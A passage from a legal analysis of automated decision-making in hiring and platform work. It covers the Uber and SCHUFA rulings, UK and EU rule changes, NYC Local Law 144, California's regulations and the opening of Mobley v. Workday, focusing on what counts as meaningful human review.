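According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber said that its software first used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud. Two members of an operational risk team then made the decision, following internal protocols that required them to analyse facts beyond the software's output. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber* adds that the two employees had to agree unanimously before closing an account. As described, this is a stronger safeguard than most employers have for rejecting job applicants.

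The district court accepted the explanation in 2021 and found that there had been "meaningful human intervention". On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed for three of the four drivers. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that Uber said its team in Krakow had investigated each case manually, but that Uber did not show that this was much more than a "purely symbolic act". Uber had offered no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a driver after a fraud signal before deciding whether to close the account. BDK Advokati also note that Uber did not explain how its employees had influenced the decisions, and that the court saw no evidence that Uber had given the three drivers a chance to respond.

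The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account, which the driver did not dispute, and the court considered it sufficiently plausible that a person had really intervened. The company, software and protocols were the same for all the drivers, but the outcomes differed because Uber had evidence of human involvement only in this case.

The court's emphasis on contact with the drivers is open to criticism, because two employees could reach a careful decision by studying a driver's trip records for an hour without phoning anyone, while a short interview could be a formality. But the court did not suggest that contact is the only way to prove a genuine review. Uber could instead have produced the employees' notes on the three cases, if they had made any. An employer with hundreds of applicants cannot interview them all, so its best evidence will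 usually be notes that refer to details in each CV.

Uber lost even though it described its own employees' involvement in some detail. A vendor's description of its customers' employees is even weaker evidence that a person really decided.

The court ordered Uber to give the drivers information about the decisions. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that Uber had to pay €584,000 in October 2023 for failing to comply, plus €4,000 for each further day.

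In August 2026, after a separate complaint by French drivers, the Dutch data protection authority imposed a much larger fine on Uber of €824,990,000. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the authority found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber had automatically suspended drivers suspected of fraud, and automatically suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings. In *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator, CNIL, attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention".

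*Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, by Sterling, reports Uber's reply that its policies include human reviews and that it had never automated permanent removals. Uber also called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes temporary suspensions, which also cost drivers income. Uber has appealed, and the courts may reduce or cancel the fine. But a policy that includes human review is again evidence only of how the process was designed, and the appeal will presumably require Uber to show what happened to particular drivers. A Dutch collective claim by WIE International alleges that Uber's automated pay-setting and ride allocation also breach Article 22.

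### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

Uber both produced the score and made the final decision. In recruitment, the vendor's software usually produces the score and the employer acts on it. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar division of labour in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued, much as vendors of hiring tools do, that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

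The court rejected this. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another organisation "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person (*Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)*). The court relied on the German court's finding that an insufficient score led "in almost all cases" to refusal of the loan (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Whether a score counts as a decision therefore depends on how the recipient uses it.

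The court also wanted to prevent a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could ask the bank for an explanation, but the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would not have to explain it to the applicant. Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, concludes that the agency, not just the lender, must comply with Article 22. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* likewise treats the judgment as extending the article to service providers that generate scores.

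This is awkward for vendors because their legal position depends on how customers use their tools. Suppose two employers buy the same five-band tool. One reads every file and often interviews people from the lower bands, so the label is probably not a decision. The other opens only the files in the top two bands and rejects everyone else. For the rejected applicants, the label is at least as decisive as the credit score was in SCHUFA. PageUp's advice that the label should not be the "most important factor" is some evidence that it did not intend such use, but a court applying SCHUFA would look at what the employer did.

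Whether the vendor is then responsible depends on whether it is a controller or a processor. SCHUFA was a controller with its own database of consumers. Vendors of hiring software usually present themselves as processors, which handle data only on a customer's instructions, and Article 22 does not bind processors directly. If the vendor really is a processor, the employer is responsible for the label as well as the rejection. A vendor that collects candidate profiles for its own database and scores them for many employers looks much more like SCHUFA. In either case, the vendor now has a legal reason to find out how often its customers depart from the labels.

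### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what the applicant can learn

When Article 22 applies, Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union explained this phrase in February 2025, in a case against the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her as not creditworthy enough. The judgment describes her long attempt to enforce an earlier order for information.

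The Court of Justice of the European Union says in its press release that the controller must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. The controller could explain how far different personal data would have changed the result, but sending a complicated formula would not be enough. In the earlier example of four skills weighted 5, 3, 1 and 1, an applicant might learn that the software missed the first skill, which reduced the score from 10 to 5 and kept the applicant out of the top band. An applicant who has that skill would then know what to contest.

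Uber had refused to explain its fraud detection, partly by claiming trade secrecy. The Amsterdam court held that this claim could not justify withholding everything, and required Uber to provide information about the factors in the decisions and their relative weight. The Court of Justice later ruled that in such disputes the controller must give the allegedly secret information to the regulator or court, which weighs the applicant's interests against the company's and decides how much to disclose. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* places the Court of Justice's ruling in line with SCHUFA, since it settles the scope of the explanation, which SCHUFA had left open.

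This can put an employer in a difficult position, because PageUp does not publish its weights or the scores that separate its bands, and a general description on a public web page does not show an applicant what happened to their own CV. The contract must oblige the vendor, as a processor, to help the employer respond to people's requests. Even so, an employer would be wise to ask the vendor, before a dispute arises, whether it can retrieve the score, the skills found and the weights for one applicant.

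This right also has a limit that can favour employers. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the Uber rulings and a related one against the ride-hailing company Ola, explains that the Amsterdam court confined the right to decisions based solely on automated processing. An applicant whose file a recruiter actually read may therefore have no right under Article 15 to learn how the software scored it, even if the score mattered a good deal. Metikoš objects that the text can be read more broadly, as the Austrian regulator did in 2020. The objection seems right as policy, since a bad score can harm someone even if the recruiter only half trusted it. The AI Act's right to an explanation should eventually cover many such cases.

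### A proposed change, and one already made in the United Kingdom

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a wider package on digital rules, separate from the AI amendments that became law in July 2026. The campaign network EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal would replace a prohibition that has limited exceptions. The Commission's text would also have let companies argue that an automated decision was necessary for a contract even where a person could have made it. An employer could then have argued that automated rejection was necessary for its 400 applications, even though a recruiter could have read them in a week.

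Some member states resisted the proposal. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February, revised the Commission's plans, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that the changes to Article 22 appear to have been dropped. The EU does not seem to have amended the article, so employers should still treat it as a prohibition with three exceptions.

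The United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR as national law after leaving the EU, has already loosened its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. A decision is now "based solely on automated processing" if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

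An employer in Britain may generally make such decisions if it provides safeguards, but stricter conditions apply if it uses sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. It must tell people about the decision and let them give their views, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, describes the change as one "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*.

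This gives the employer with 400 applications a lawful option that it probably lacks in the EU. It can tell the 340 applicants that software rejected them and offer human intervention to those who want it. That may be better than claiming that a recruiter decided, because it is true and gives applicants something to act on. However, applicants must then challenge the decision themselves. Most rejected applicants probably do not, so a tool that undervalues short CVs could keep doing so despite the safeguards.

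The ICO published draft guidance on the new rules on 31 March 2026. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) includes new material on how organisations can tell whether a decision falls within Article 22A. Hogan Lovells expected a final version in the summer, but the ICO's index page, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), presents the text as a draft and keeps the older version until the new one is final. Employers should treat the draft as a strong indication of the regulator's views and check for changes before relying on its wording.

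### The ICO's audits of recruitment vendors

Between August 2023 and May 2024, the ICO also audited companies, with their consent, that develop or supply AI for finding, screening and selecting candidates. Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Audit of AI Recruitment Tools* reports that the audits produced 296 recommendations and 42 advisory notes. The companies accepted all the recommendations in full or in part, according to the ICO (2024).

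The auditors found good practice in several areas, but also a lack of accuracy testing. Some tools let recruiters filter out people with certain protected characteristics, and others guessed gender or ethnicity from a candidate's name. Some vendors collected far more personal data than they needed and kept it indefinitely in large databases, often without the candidates' knowledge. Such vendors would find it harder to present themselves as mere processors than one that only scores the CVs a customer sends it.

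These findings are better evidence than a vendor's own statement because an outside regulator examined the companies. But vendors with serious problems had good reason not to volunteer for the audits. The audits also excluded generative AI, as Inside Privacy's *ICO Audit on AI Recruitment Tools* notes, so employers can learn little from them about a tool such as PageUp's, in which a language model reads the CVs.

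The auditors mainly examined vendors, but their report also has lessons for employers. *Nine takeaways for employment lawyers from the ICO's recent audit outcomes report*, by the employment barristers at Cloisters, starts with the point that recruiters need to maintain strong oversight of the tools. The ICO then studied more than 30 employers and published the results with the draft guidance in March 2026. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making* reports as a main finding that employers often relied solely on the tools without effective human oversight. Two months later, the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) again cited evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

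The ICO's finding covers only thirty-odd employers, but those that talk to their regulator are probably more careful than average. Vendors' transparency statements usually say that recruiters make the decisions, but the ICO found that at many of these employers recruiters effectively did not.

### Platform workers: a duty to have a person decide

The EU has gone beyond Article 22 for people who get work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders and drivers. The Platform Work Directive's rules on algorithms protect the self-employed as well as employees. According to CMS's *From gig to guarantee*, the EU adopted the directive on 23 October 2024. It applies to decisions that automated systems take *or support*, so a platform cannot escape most of its duties by adding a person at the end of the process.

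Platforms must have enough staff to oversee these systems. Those staff need competence, training and authority, including the authority to override automated decisions, and platforms may not dismiss or discipline them for using that authority. Advisers in Poland's employment services lacked that protection. At least every two years, platforms must also evaluate how automated decisions affect the people working for them. They must involve workers' representatives in the evaluation and share the results with them. If the evaluation shows a high risk of discrimination, the platform must take steps such as changing the system or stopping its use.

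The strictest rule requires a human being to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, the kind of decision that Uber's drivers challenged. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. Workers can ask for a review and must receive a precise, reasoned reply in writing within two weeks.

These duties create much of the evidence that was missing in the Amsterdam case. If Uber had written reasons for each of the three drivers and replied in writing to their objections, the court could have compared the replies with the software's output. A platform could still automate the letters, but identical reasons for hundreds of drivers would suggest that nobody had considered each driver individually.

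The deadline for member states to put the directive into national law passed on 2 December 2026, and it is too early to tell how many met it. Before the deadline, Parekh and Bell's *EU Platform Work Directive* described uncertainty about implementation, and CMS reported that Hungary had taken no steps. O'Byrne's *A Practical Roadmap for Employer Compliance with the EU Platform Work Directive* reported that Ireland had begun work on legislation, and advised employers to start preparing on the basis of the directive itself. Workers in a country that is late cannot normally sue a private platform directly under the directive, but national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible.

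The directive does not cover an ordinary employer that advertises a job and receives 400 applications. The employer could still adopt the rule on written reasons, since that would help it under Article 22.

### What the employer would have to show for 400 applicants

The EU employer has a reasonable case for the 60 applicants in the top two bands if it can show the recruiter's authority and training, and if the notes on each file contain details that the label could not have supplied, such as "strong match, but no night shifts, which the ward needs". If the notes only repeat the label, the employer would be in roughly Uber's position.

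No one reviewed the other 340 applications. A manager choosing the cut-off or rejecting them all with a single click would not count as human review, since the regulators' test requires someone to consider the data. The necessity argument is weak for 400 applications, so the employer has probably breached Article 22 unless it can rely on consent or a national law that authorises the practice.

In a dispute over the 340, PageUp's advice against relying on the label alone would mostly help the applicants' lawyers, who could show that PageUp had warned the employer.

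If the employer has a recruiter read the remaining files, the recruiter need not spend equal time on each, since a CV without a legally required licence takes a few seconds to reject. If the final log shows that 3 of the 15 people invited to interview came from the lower bands, and records why, the employer can give a court the kind of figures and examples that Uber did not have.

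## New York City and California: duties that depend on how much the human decides

New York City's Local Law 144 regulates a hiring tool only if the tool's output counts for more than anything else the recruiter considers. Employers that give a tool this much weight must obtain a yearly bias audit, publish a summary of it and notify applicants. California's privacy regulations similarly exempt employers whose staff are properly involved in each decision, but the state's civil rights regulations apply however much a person decides.

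### The audit, the summary and the notice

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* prohibits employers from screening applicants, or employees up for promotion, with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. Employers must publish the date they started using the tool and a summary of the latest audit. At least ten business days before using the tool, they must also notify applicants who live in the city of the planned use and of the qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess.

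The notice must explain how to request a different selection process or an accommodation. But under the rule that implements the law, the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), an employer does not have to provide a different process. For example, it may refuse an applicant's request for a person to read their CV, unless another law, such as disability law, requires it to agree. A law firm's note, DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), nevertheless describes the option to make a request as a right to "opt out".

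The audit compares results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. It uses an impact ratio, as Warden AI does, but the rule defines the ratio in two ways. For a tool that scores people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. For a tool that selects or classifies people, the auditor compares the share of each group that moves forward or receives a given classification.

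A five-band tool does both, since it turns a score into a label. In the earlier example of 200 men and 200 women, an audit of the scores alone would show a perfect ratio of 1.00, but an audit of each band would show twice as many men as women in the top two. An employer that looks only at candidates in the top bands should therefore check whether its auditor tested the scores or the bands.

The auditor must normally use historical data, meaning results from real applicants. An employer can rely on other employers' data only if it also gave the auditor its own data or has never used the tool. The auditor may use test data only if there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit. In one of the rule's examples, an employer with enough data from three years of use may not rely on a test-data audit.

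This limits how much a vendor's audit can help its customers. PageUp offers a Local Law 144 audit report through Warden AI, which used its own dataset to test SquarePeg's tool. If Warden used test data for PageUp too, a customer that has just started using Skills Matching could rely on the report, but a large employer with several years of results probably could not.

No result counts as failing the audit. The rule illustrates the calculation with a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", where 75 per cent of Hispanic men score above the median but only 25 per cent of Asian women do, an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144. The employer would still risk a claim under federal, state or city discrimination law, and the published figure would help the claimant.

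The employer is responsible for all of this, although a vendor may arrange the audit. Penalties are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, but each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

### No record of human oversight

The audit and its summary cover the tool's results, and the notice covers its use. None of them describes what a human reviewer did, so an employer could comply even if no one opened an applicant's file. Applicants can ask in writing about the type and source of the data and the employer's retention policy, but the law gives them no right to learn who decided or why.

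Under Local Law 144, human involvement affects only whether the law applies. An employer that considers itself exempt does not have to record its reasons or notify the city or applicants. By contrast, a vendor that claims an exception from the high-risk rules in the EU's AI Act must document its reasoning and register the tool.

### PageUp's advice and the city's definition

The law covers a tool only if the employer uses its output to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's rule limits this phrase to three situations, and PageUp's advice follows them almost exactly.

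| The city's rule: a tool is covered if the employer | PageUp's advice | What would show the employer's practice |
|---|---|---|
| Relies solely on the output, with no other factors considered | Do not use the label as the sole factor | What else the recruiter considered, including for rejected applicants |
| Gives the output more weight than any other criterion | Do not use it as the most important factor | The criteria and their weights, and how often results departed from the label |
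| Uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human decisions | Do not use it to overrule human decision-making | Cases in which a recruiter changed their mind after seeing the label |

The law does not apply to an employer that actually follows this advice. PageUp is therefore telling its customers how to avoid the audit, while also offering an audit report to those who may need one. This is sensible, because PageUp cannot know how each customer will behave.

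Other vendors do much the same. ADP's *Profile Relevance FAQ* (2026) states that ADP does not intend employers to let the rating outweigh their other criteria, and it addresses the other two situations in similar language. But the rule concerns how the employer uses the output, so a customer that gives the rating the most weight is still subject to the law, even if ADP did not intend that use.

Even the employer may struggle to say how much weight the label receives. Suppose the employer's written policy gives the label 30 per cent of the weight, and experience and the cover letter 35 per cent each. The five labels are worth 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 points. The applicants have similar backgrounds, so the recruiter gives each of them between 60 and 70 points on both experience and the letter. A label one step higher then adds 7.5 points to an applicant's total, while the other two criteria together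 can make a difference of at most 7. An applicant with a better label therefore always ranks higher, although the label has the lowest weight in the policy.

Employers can also choose how to count the criteria. In the earlier example, the law applies because the label has a weight of 40 per cent, while work history and cover letter have 30 per cent each. If the employer combines work history and cover letter into a single criterion, "the recruiter's assessment of the file", that criterion has a weight of 60 per cent and the label is no longer the heaviest. The tool then falls outside the law, although recruiters need not change how they work.

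The 400 applications are an easier case. The rule defines screening as determining whether someone should advance in the hiring process, so rejecting the 340 applicants before the interview stage counts as screening. The recruiter considered nothing about them except the label, which is clearly sole reliance. If the job is at an office in New York City, the employer needs the audit and the published summary, and must notify the applicants who live in the city. The employer must give this notice before it uses the tool, so it has to decide in advance how its recruiters will work. It should probably give the notice unless it is sure they will open every file.

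### What researchers found on employers' websites

The best evidence on how employers responded is *Null Compliance* (2024), by researchers including some from Cornell University and the Data & Society Research Institute. In October and November 2023, 155 trained students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked the students' findings. They also had Consumer Reports email the employers, which turned up two more audits.

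The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. Only 11 employers had posted both. The sample leaned towards professional jobs because most of it came from employers that had hired Cornell graduates. The students also could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

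The 95 per cent of employers with missing audits did not necessarily break the law. An employer may use no such tool, may never have heard of the law, may have decided that its tool is not covered, or may be hiding a bad result. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider cannot tell a breach from a lawful exemption. Of the 26 employers that replied to the emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and another said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City.

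Some employers seem to have misunderstood the test. *New York City’s Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024), a summary by the accountants' society NYSSCPA of Wall Street Journal reporting, quotes Ben Fichter, whose firm ConductorAI has audited tools for a few dozen vendors. He says many employers claim that their tool "doesn't entirely replace human decision-making" and so is not covered. But a tool is also covered if a person makes the decision and gives the tool's score the most weight. Fichter's firm would gain from a broader law, but *Null Compliance* reports similar statements on employers' own websites. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was not covered.

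The audits that employers did publish may make hiring tools look fairer than they are. Of 386 impact ratios, only nine were below 0.8, the level below which US regulators traditionally start to suspect discrimination. But in a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many tools on the market fall below that level, and several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers with the worst figures also have the most to gain from deciding that the law does not apply to them.

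Later counts were still low. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that around 25 companies had filed audits by September 2024, and that some employers were avoiding the tools. Gerchick et al. (2025) searched for every public audit up to early November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. These included audits for about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

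### The Comptroller's audit of the city

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper, the review called the enforcement system "ineffective". The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, relied mainly on complaints. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75 per cent never reached the department. In one case, the hotline told the caller to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a post on the blog of a firm that sells bias audits.

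The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence, the data and the way the employer posted the results. These violations were not proven, and some may have been minor, but a few borderline cases can't explain so large a difference. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

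The choice of companies matters even more, because all 32 had published an audit and so had at least behaved as if the law might apply. The Comptroller found weaknesses in how the city checks employers that publish audits, but neither review could show whether the larger group of employers that published nothing were right to treat themselves as exempt.

Six months earlier, Vilda Vera Mayuga, who then headed the department, had told the City Council that the department had received few complaints, had no expertise in AI or discrimination, and had been given no extra resources for this law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The small number of complaints is poor evidence that employers were complying, because applicants cannot see how a recruiter weighed a score, and those who complained by phone may have reached the wrong agency.

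The department replied to the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. According to Timko and Schmidt, the department agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and another in part, including handling complaints better and using interviews and tool demonstrations. It declined to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. Rejecting these two recommendations seems unwise, because they concerned the employers that the complaints system is least likely to reach.

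Enforcement may have become tougher since then. The law firm WilmerHale's alert *Don’t Try This in New York City* (November 2026) reports that the department now has a larger budget, more staff and a research and analytics division. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously directed consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* describes an October 2026 city strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws against AI companies. WilmerHale advises companies to inventory their automated employment decision tools and decide what records to preserve before the department contacts them.

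More staff should make defective audits easier to catch. But to challenge a claimed exemption, an investigator must still establish how recruiters weighed a score, and Local Law 144 does not require anyone to record that. An employer that kept such a record would be in a much better position than one that could produce only its vendor's advice.

### California's civil rights regulations

California's Civil Rights Council writes rules under the state's main employment discrimination law. Since 1 October 2025, its regulations have covered any computational process that makes an employment decision or "facilitates human decision making" about one. Coverage does not depend on how much a person decides, so a system is covered even if a recruiter reads every file and treats its label as a minor factor.

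The regulations make clear that discrimination law applies to these systems and add to the records that employers must keep, but they do not require a bias audit or a human review. An employer must keep its employment records for four years from the making of the record or the employment decision, whichever is later. These records include the data that goes into the system, its results, and any data used to customise it for that employer.

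The employer with 400 applications would have to keep all 400 CVs and labels, including those of the 340 people whose files nobody opened. It should also keep the list of skills and their weights, since these are selection criteria. Some of this data will be on the vendor's servers. PageUp tells customers that Amazon's service does not store or log the language model's inputs or outputs. That protects applicants' privacy, but the skills the model found in a CV will be lost unless PageUp or the employer saves them. ADP lists a retention period of three years for job descriptions, so a Californian customer would need its own copy for the fourth year.

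A recruiter who writes down a reason for each rejection must keep those notes for four years, but the duty to preserve records does not require the recruiter to write any. Employers would probably still be safer with notes. The preserved labels and results would show that nobody from the bottom three bands got an interview, and without notes, the employer would have little evidence that anything except the label explained this.

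The regulations also make evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to discrimination claims and defences. A court can consider the quality, effectiveness, recency and scope of the testing, its results, and what the employer did in response.

PageUp's monthly audits would be strong on recency but weaker on scope, because California also prohibits discrimination by age and disability, which the audits do not cover. No vendor can respond to the results on the employer's behalf. If an employer knew that its own cut-off passed men at twice the rate of women and kept using it, the testing would help the applicant's case more than the employer's.

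Vendors may also be liable. The regulations define an agent as anyone who performs a traditional employer function on an employer's behalf, such as screening applicants, including through an automated system. An agent counts as an employer under the discrimination law, a theory that a federal court had already allowed applicants to pursue in *Mobley v. Workday*. A vendor that only sells software can reasonably argue that it does not screen anyone, but that argument is weaker if recruiters see only the applicants whom the software put in the top bands. Assuring customers that humans make the decisions would not settle the matter, because the definition covers functions that the system performs only in part.

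### California's privacy regulations

The California Privacy Protection Agency has separate regulations on ADMT. They apply to for-profit businesses that meet certain thresholds, such as annual revenue above about $26.6 million, and protect applicants and employees as well as customers. Businesses that already use ADMT for significant decisions, including hiring, must comply with the main duties by 1 January 2027.

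These regulations cover a technology only if it replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. Someone is involved in the required sense only if that person:

- knows how to interpret and use the output;
- reviews and analyses the output and any other information relevant to the decision;
- has authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

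An earlier draft of California's rules would also have covered technology whose output was a key factor in a human decision. The agency dropped this in 2025, after businesses objected that the rules were too broad. New York City similarly narrowed its rule. According to NYSSCPA, the first version would have required audits of most such tools.

For the 340 unread applications, nobody reviewed any other information, so the tool was ADMT, even if the recruiter rejected all 340 with one click. For the 60 applicants whose files the recruiter read, whether the tool was ADMT depends on the recruiter's authority and on whether they understood the labels. The vendor can help recruiters understand the labels. A recruiter whose only source is PageUp's public statement would know that the label reflects skills alone, but not what separates a "Potential Match" from a "Poor Match", so it is doubtful that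 they know how to interpret the output.

An employer that uses ADMT must notify applicants before using it, and must explain on request how the tool worked and how the employer used its output. Applicants can normally opt out, but the employer need not offer an opt-out if it lets them appeal to a qualified human reviewer. A second exception applies if the employer uses the tool solely to assess applicants' ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. PageUp publishes no accuracy figures, so an employer that wanted to use the second exception would have to obtain them privately or test the tool.

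The employer must also carry out a risk assessment. For ADMT, the assessment must describe the tool's logic, its assumptions and limitations, its output, and how the employer will use that output to make decisions. It must weigh the benefits against the risks to people's privacy and list the employer's safeguards. An employer that starts using such a tool now must complete the assessment before using it, while one that was already using the tool before 2026 has until the end of 2027. The employer must keep the assessment for as long as it uses the tool or for five years after completing the assessment, whichever is longer.

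An honest assessment for the 400 applications would state that a recruiter reads the top two bands and that the label alone eliminates everyone else. That is more informative than anything Local Law 144 requires. But the assessment records a plan, so it would not show whether a recruiter read a particular file.

A vendor that makes ADMT available to another business for significant decisions must give that business all the facts it has that the business needs for its risk assessment. This duty applies only to ADMT trained on personal information. The text used to train large language models normally includes personal information, so the duty may well apply to PageUp. PageUp could dispute this, because it does not train the model on customers' data and has few details of the original training. A vendor that handles data on an employer's behalf must in any case cooperate with the employer's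 risk assessment.

The vendor's duty is also somewhat circular, because whether the five-band tool is ADMT depends on whether recruiters read the files, and PageUp cannot tell that from its own design documents. A cautious vendor would prepare the facts for every Californian customer. PageUp's California entry covers only the civil rights regulations, so an employer that needs a risk assessment will have to ask PageUp for more information.

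### The same tool under two tests

New York City's test depends on how much weight the software's output receives, while California's privacy test depends on whether a competent person with authority examined the case. The same software can therefore meet one test but not the other.

| What happens to an applicant's file | New York City | California privacy regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody opens it, and the label decides | Covered | Covered |
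| A trained recruiter with authority reads it but gives the label the most weight | Covered | Probably not covered |
| The same recruiter gives the label a fifth of the weight, less than another factor | Not covered | Not covered |
| A recruiter who does not understand the labels reads it and gives the label a fifth of the weight | Not covered | Probably covered |

California's civil rights regulations apply to every row, and Colorado's law, which has a lower threshold, probably would too. An employer that recruits in all these places needs to know who read each file, what that person understood about the tool, and roughly how much the label counted, because it cannot rely on one general sentence about human decisions.

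California's privacy test seems better than New York City's as a test of human involvement. An investigator can check, at least in part, whether a recruiter had training, authority and the CV, but not how much weight the recruiter privately gave a label. California's test is still weak because a recruiter may read the whole file and follow the label every time. Experiments are needed to measure how often that happens.

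### Are high thresholds a good idea?

High thresholds spare employers from paying for audits and assessments of tools that hardly affect anyone. They also reduce the number of notices, which helps applicants, who already struggle with them. In *Null Compliance*, the trained students often failed to find the required documents within 30 minutes, and only 31 per cent of the records they took to be audit reports actually were.

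One argument for a high threshold is that it gives employers a reason to have a person properly review every file, if doing so exempts them from the law. *Null Compliance* accepts that the exemption may encourage employers to rely less on these tools, but considers it the law's main defect.

This argument is less convincing given how much work each option takes. For an employer that fills 50 similar vacancies a year, reading the other 340 files each time would take about 1,400 hours, most of a working year for one recruiter. A single annual audit can cover all 50 vacancies, and the vendor may already have arranged one. Writing a policy that recruiters consider other factors takes an afternoon. If nobody checks whether recruiters follow the policy, the threshold gives the employer a much stronger reason to write the policy than to read the files.

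Publishing an audit also exposes an employer to a risk that it could avoid by claiming an exemption. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum penalty at $547,500 a year, but a discrimination suit based on a bad impact ratio could cost far more. An employer with a poor result may reasonably conclude that not publishing is cheaper, especially if the city rarely investigates.

*Null Compliance* proposes to cover any system that produces a simplified score or ranking of job seekers, regardless of how the employer claims to use it. Applicants would then have the same protection at every employer that used the same tool. Employers whose recruiters ignore the score would also have to obtain an audit, but this does not seem a great hardship, since they could switch the score off.

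The proposal is persuasive for the audit and the notice. The tool's tendency to favour one group does not depend on how a recruiter describes their thinking, and applicants have an interest in knowing that software scored them. The case for an exemption is stronger for duties such as an appeal to a human reviewer, which add little if a competent person has already read the file. But an employer that claims such an exemption should have to keep evidence of that reading. A careful employer would only need to write a few lines per applicant, while an employer that had left 340 files unopened could not honestly produce the evidence.

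## Vendor statements in court and before consumer protection authorities

The main American lawsuit over AI hiring software, *Mobley v. Workday*, is largely a dispute about who rejected the applicants. Workday says its customers did, and in November 2026 it told the court it was a software vendor that "made none of the decisions" the applicants challenge, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Vendors write much the same in transparency statements, but in a lawsuit the other side can test the claim. Mobley's lawyers have done so partly by quoting Workday's website.

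### A vendor as the employer's agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, alleges that more than 100 applications he made to companies using Workday's platform all failed. He submitted one at 12.55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1.50 a.m. His main claim is "disparate impact", meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group whether or not anyone intended it. Mobley must show a significant disparity, identify the practice, and show that the practice caused it.

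Federal discrimination law binds employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that a software vendor is neither. In her July 2024 ruling, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, because the plaintiff, Mobley, had found the jobs without its help. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, had argued that Workday was an employment agency, which Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) calls a "novel position".

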